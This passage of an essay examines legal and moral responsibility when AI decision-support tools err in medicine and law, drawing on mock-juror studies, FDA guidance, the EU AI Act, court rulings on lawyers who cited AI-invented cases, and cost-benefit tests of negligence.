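*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn will cause harms for which nobody is responsible. In Matthias's view, it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do, so control passes from the maker to the operator, and responsibility passes with it. If the machine does not behave as described, the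 maker is responsible.

A machine that keeps learning after its sale can fail without any fault by its operator or maker. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. The operator gave no wrong command, and the maker could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

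Matthias argues that having a human check the machine does not close the responsibility gap. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert could confirm every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Selection systems raise a similar problem, because doctors use them to avoid reading all the studies, and a duty to read everything would remove most of the benefit. But the two cases differ, since opening two trials takes far less time than finding them.

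The best reply to Matthias is that someone can control a risk without predicting each accident. A dog's owner doesn't know whom it will bite, but can keep it on a lead. The company behind a selection system can't foresee that a particular answer will omit a trial on failing kidneys, but it can measure how often the system's answers omit such trials and decide whether to release the product. Matthias accepts that a lift maker might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers, but doubts that a safer product would always have been available.

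Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. The law can make a company pay without finding anyone to blame, as it does with employers. A company can also explain what went wrong when nobody deserves blame. Some harm will still be nobody's fault, as is already common in medicine.

### Blame for the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) warns against the opposite mistake of blaming someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the system.

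Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room did not directly show how much cooling water there was, and the auxiliary tank from which the operators had to infer it stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with filters. A doctor who prescribes a drug because the system left out the one trial that counted against it is in much the same position as those operators.

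Another of Elish's cases shows the limits of the crumple zone idea. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been streaming a television show on a phone, so even in a case that looks like a crumple zone, the nearest human can be at fault as well as easy to blame.

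Practitioners have more control than plant operators. They can choose whether to use the tool and can open the references, and they hold a licence because the public expects them to use their judgement. If they could always blame the tool, they would have less reason to check it. These are good reasons to hold a doctor responsible for an error the doctor could have found, for example by reading that a cited trial excluded patients with failing kidneys, but poor ones if the system never showed the doctor the relevant trial.

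### The standard of care

Courts compare what a doctor did with a standard of care, and do not require the doctor to be right every time. That standard traditionally meant what other doctors normally do. Some American courts have moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would have done, whatever the custom. English courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way, and since 1997 that body's opinion must also withstand logical scrutiny.

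A doctor who uses a selection system can face legal challenge for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. The patient's lawyer can ask why the doctor trusted a machine in the first case, or why they ignored a warning on the screen in the second. Cases in which the doctor rejected wrong advice and spared the patient don't reach court, because nobody sues over them.

In the United States, a jury of laypeople usually decides malpractice cases after hearing experts hired by both sides. In Germany, judges decide, relying heavily on independent experts appointed by the court. Real malpractice cases about AI are still rare, and most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have studied people who play the role of juror or expert.

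### What mock jurors decide

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first such experiment, which analyzed responses from 1,356 American adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

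Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at German university hospitals. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
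| Standard | Other dose | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Non-standard | Same dose | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Non-standard | Other dose | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Americans judged either dose, usual or unusual, more reasonable when the AI agreed with it. No group rated doctors who accepted unusual advice from the AI significantly lower than doctors who rejected it, although legal scholars had feared that malpractice law would punish doctors for accepting such advice. Every group gave its lowest average rating to doctors who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice.

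Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the American pattern held up after three years. The AI's agreement made a difference of about 1.2 points in 2020 but only 0.4 in 2023. The two studies recruited participants through different companies, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion, but the later figure suggests a modest effect.

Work on radiologists found larger differences. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the scenario did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

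Rejecting right advice therefore looked worse than following wrong advice, which could affect doctors' decisions. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI, and either mistake would do the same harm. If p is the probability that the AI is right, then using the rounded figures, the doctor's chance of losing in court is 0.5(1 − p) after following the AI and 0.75p after rejecting it. Rejecting it is legally safer only if p is below 40%, but it is better for the patient whenever p is below 50%. If p is between 40% and 50%, the doctor has to choose between the patient's interests and their own legal safety.

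Mistakes are seldom equally risky for the doctor. Following an AI's false alarm usually leads to an extra scan rather than a lawsuit. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, researcher Grayson Baird says radiologists are under pressure to go along with AI because wrongly disagreeing with it can be used against them. When they follow a false alarm, patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests.

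The same team tested a remedy in a study published in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed on a scan the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, both before and after. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double reading. The lower figure raises the 40% threshold in the example to about 49%, which removes most of the pressure to defer.

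The second radiologist had missed the bleed twice, so participants seem to have rewarded the effort and not the result. That is a sensible way to judge a decision, but hospitals could adopt double reading as a formality that protects them in court but helps few patients. For doctors who use selection systems, the equivalent of double reading would be to note their own answer before consulting the system.

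Participants were also less likely to side with the patient against the radiologist when they were told how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information cut the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. A doctor who relied on a selection system might similarly want the jury to know how many relevant studies such systems miss.

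All of these participants decided alone, from a short text, without hearing experts argue. The experiments also had them judge only the doctor, not the AI's maker or the hospital, so the results do not show whether people would still hold the doctor responsible for the others' failures if they could blame them too.

### The American test of independent review

An exemption in US medical device law assumes that professionals can check a machine's advice. Software that recommends treatments may count as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as studies and guidelines, and its recommendations must be for health professionals, not patients. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review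 the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The first condition excludes AI that reads scans, but a system that selects written evidence could qualify.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance dated 29 January 2026, gives the agency's current reading of the law. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in testing. The software should also flag missing patient information. FDA's examples of acceptable output include a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, provided that the software meets the other conditions.

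FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can pass, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it. However, the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has not defined which decisions are "time critical". A doctor with ten minutes per patient may have no more time to read trials than one in an emergency room.

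A doctor who sees only selected studies can review only part of the basis for a recommendation. The doctor can open the studies in the answer, but the recommendation also rests on the assumption that the other studies would not change it, and the doctor can't check that by reading the selected ones. In the earlier example of the ten trials, a doctor who carefully appraised the four that the system showed was 94% sure that a treatment worked, although the probability based on the full record was 6%.

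FDA's guidance partly adopts the stricter meaning. It calls for recommendations based on inputs that "do not omit material information". In its example about cancer drugs, the software also shows the doctor how it selected the studies, identifies the full reports and summarises the strength of each study. A system that did this and listed the relevant studies it had left out would give the doctor a fair chance of noticing a biased selection. A system that only attached references to a paragraph would not, even if it explained that it picks the passages most similar to the question, because the doctor could learn little from that about which trials are missing.

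The legal test is also based on what the software is intended for, not how doctors use it. A company can give doctors everything they need to review a recommendation, even if hardly any of them do. It then avoids regulation because the doctor is supposed to check, and if the patient sues, it can argue that the doctor should have checked.

### The European duty of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Organisations that use such a system must assign the oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

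None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for systems on a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The duty may not cover many selection systems. The list of sensitive uses includes tools that help judges research the law, but not tools that help lawyers do so. It also includes systems that grade pupils or decide who gets public benefits, but probably not a chatbot that suggests a reading programme to a teacher or a parenting programme to a social worker. A medical tool is covered mainly if it counts as a medical device that needs approval from an outside body.

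Where the duty applies, it has the same weakness as the American test. A doctor who has the authority to override an answer and thorough training in automation bias still cannot see a trial that the system did not retrieve. Article 14 could help if regulators decided that effective oversight requires information about omissions.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Courts have been far stricter with lawyers. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on two cases together. In *Ayinde*, a barrister had cited five rulings that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited were invented; the client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had trusted it. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, and it referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

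American courts reached the same conclusion. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in an opening brief were fabricated. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, whatever its source. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, but did not punish their firm. One of the lawyers had pasted in citations from ChatGPT, and the others had put their names to the filings without checking the citations.

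In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and indicated that the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more candid. The court therefore treated the lawyer's duty to explain the mistake as separate from the mistake itself.

Strictness about invented cases makes sense because they are easy to check. A lawyer can look up the citation in a legal database and know within a minute or two whether the ruling exists. Reading the ruling takes longer but has a clear end. An invented case is also evidence that nobody looked, since almost any check would have exposed it.

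Checking for missing rulings has no clear end point. The tenant's lawyer can confirm all six rulings in the tool's answer and still not know about a seventh that defeats the argument. To be sure that none exists, the lawyer would have to search everything the courts have published, and finding nothing might only mean that the search terms were wrong. Databases that list later cases citing a given ruling help, but they will not find a contrary ruling that cites none of the six.

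Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer must tell the court about a binding ruling against their client if the other side has not mentioned it, but only if the lawyer knows of it. A client who loses because their lawyer missed a ruling may still sue the lawyer. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), the California Supreme Court held that lawyers should search reasonably and find the rules that standard research would readily uncover.

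The California lawyer's opponents in *Noland* also missed the invented quotations, so the court refused to award them legal fees. Opponents are therefore an unreliable safeguard even against errors that are easy to detect.

### When a check is worth its cost

An economic test of negligence explains why a duty to check can be reasonable for one kind of error and not another. It comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept someone on board. In Hand's formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

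B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution prevents only some of the harm, P should be the reduction in probability.

Suppose checking a recommendation costs $30 of a doctor's time and catches half of all errors, and an uncaught error costs the patient $10,000. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases, a check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100, which is more than $30, so the doctor should check. If the system improves and is wrong in only 0.2% of cases, a check prevents an average loss of $10 and is no longer worth making. The break-even error rate is 0.6%.

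| Per 10,000 recommendations | 2% error rate | 0.2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 20 |
| Loss if nobody checks | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Loss that checks prevent | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of checking | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Patients are much better off with the improved system, but 20 of them still suffer a loss. Under this test, no doctor was negligent in failing to check, so if only negligent doctors have to pay, these patients receive no compensation.

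This strengthens the case for making the system's maker liable, because the maker may be able to prevent the same errors more cheaply. Suppose the company gives a million such recommendations a year and could halve its remaining errors for $2 million. It would spend $2 per recommendation to save $10, while a doctor's check would cost $30 to save the same amount. Without liability, the company has less reason to spend the money, since the losses fall on patients. A negligence rule could also give it a reason, but patients would have to prove what the company could have fixed inside a system they can't examine. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm from its errors whether or not it was careless.

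The result depends on the numbers. If an error costs $100,000, a check saves $100 even at the lower error rate, so doctors should keep checking when the stakes are high. The example also leaves out cases where checking leads a doctor to replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. If this happened to 1% of correct recommendations, and the new errors were as harmful as the others, the net saving at the 2% error rate would fall from $100 to $2, and a check would no longer be justified even at that rate.

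Courts rarely do this arithmetic in malpractice cases. They mostly look at what other doctors do. One exception is *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington State's supreme court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. A court could likewise decide that doctors should open the report of the main trial behind a risky recommendation, even if few do.

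### What a disclaimer can do

Makers of AI tools commonly state in their terms of use that the output is not professional advice and that the user must verify it. A specific warning can be useful. If a company states that its library contains few trials in children, a doctor knows to search elsewhere when treating a child. In Matthias's terms, this works like a manual, because it gives the operator some control over what happens. A general warning that any answer may be wrong gives the doctor no such control.

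Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Automation complacency*. They argue that a product its vendor describes as decision support in fact replaces the clinician's decision if no clinician could assess the reasons for a recommendation in the time available. They conclude that no one can then be assigned responsibility for what follows. This conclusion goes too far, since a court could still hold the vendor responsible for selling a product that people could not use as described. But they are right that busy workplaces push clinicians to accept recommendations unread, and a vendor that advertises how much time its tool saves should expect this.

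A disclaimer also has limited legal force against patients, who never agreed to it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and noted that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. A licensed professional is in a weaker position than that customer, because a professional's job includes checking.

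The European Union has gone further with a new product liability directive, which covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract. But the directive does not treat information as a product, so a company might argue that its software worked properly and that the fault lay in the medical content.

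An American federal appeals court faced a similar question about a book in 1991, when it ruled against two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but it compared aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, to a compass. A selection system resembles the encyclopedia when it accurately summarises a mistaken trial, but is more like a faulty compass when its ranking hides a sound trial.

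### Dividing accountability

Professionals disagree about who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for a bad outcome from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The 2020 article *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* reported that courts in the UK and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold developers of medical AI liable.

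Making the practitioner answer for everything is simple, because the patient knows whom to ask. The World Medical Association also holds that final responsibility lies with the doctor. But this approach makes doctors answer for errors they could not have found, and gives the company little reason to prevent them. A better starting point is to ask who could have prevented the failure at a reasonable cost.

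| Why the patient got the wrong treatment | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The doctor did not mention the failing kidneys | The doctor |
| The hospital chose an untested tool or left no time to open references | The hospital |
| The system missed or misreported an available trial | The company |
| All the available evidence pointed the wrong way | Nobody at the time |

The law focuses on the practitioner, but employers often have power over these failures too. A hospital decides which tool to install, how many patients each doctor sees, and whether doctors give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. It usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, so it has some incentive to make these decisions well. A lawyer who works alone has no employer, and a social worker's employer may be a public authority that is hard to sue.

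The strongest objection to making companies strictly liable is that they would pay for the harm they cause without earning anything for the harm they prevent. A company whose tool saved ten patients for every one it injured could still go bankrupt. In the example with the 0.2% error rate, the expected loss is $20 per recommendation. OpenEvidence earns roughly 30 cents per consultation, judging by its reported revenue and number of consultations. If only one consultation in 100 had stakes like those in the example, liability would still cost an average of 20 cents per consultation. The company might start charging doctors or refuse to answer the riskiest questions, and some patients would be worse off.

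A narrower rule would make companies liable when their system misses or misreports a study that was in its library and would have changed the recommendation. This targets errors that the company can measure and reduce. The rule would work only if the system recorded what it retrieved, so courts could presume that the system missed the study if the company kept no record. The doctor would remain liable for leaving out facts about the patient and for skipping checks that take little effort relative to the risk. Without that duty, doctors could stop checking and leave the company to pay for the harm.

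Patients whose treatment failed through nobody's fault would still get nothing. Since the 1970s, New Zealand has had a public scheme that covers injuries, including many from medical treatment, without requiring proof of fault. It spreads the cost across society, as Matthias suggests for accidents that nobody could control. Such a scheme compensates people more reliably than a court does, but it gives companies and hospitals little reason to be careful unless they must pay more into it when their errors do more harm.

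Professional bodies can decide which checks their members must make, though they are poorly placed to pay compensation. A medical body might require doctors to consult the main trial before they start a treatment that could kill, and let them rely on the tool for routine doses if it has passed an independent test. Doctors who met that standard would have a good defence in court, and those who ignored it could be disciplined before anyone was harmed. The body would have to revise the standard as error rates change, because a check that is useful now may become unnecessary within a few years.
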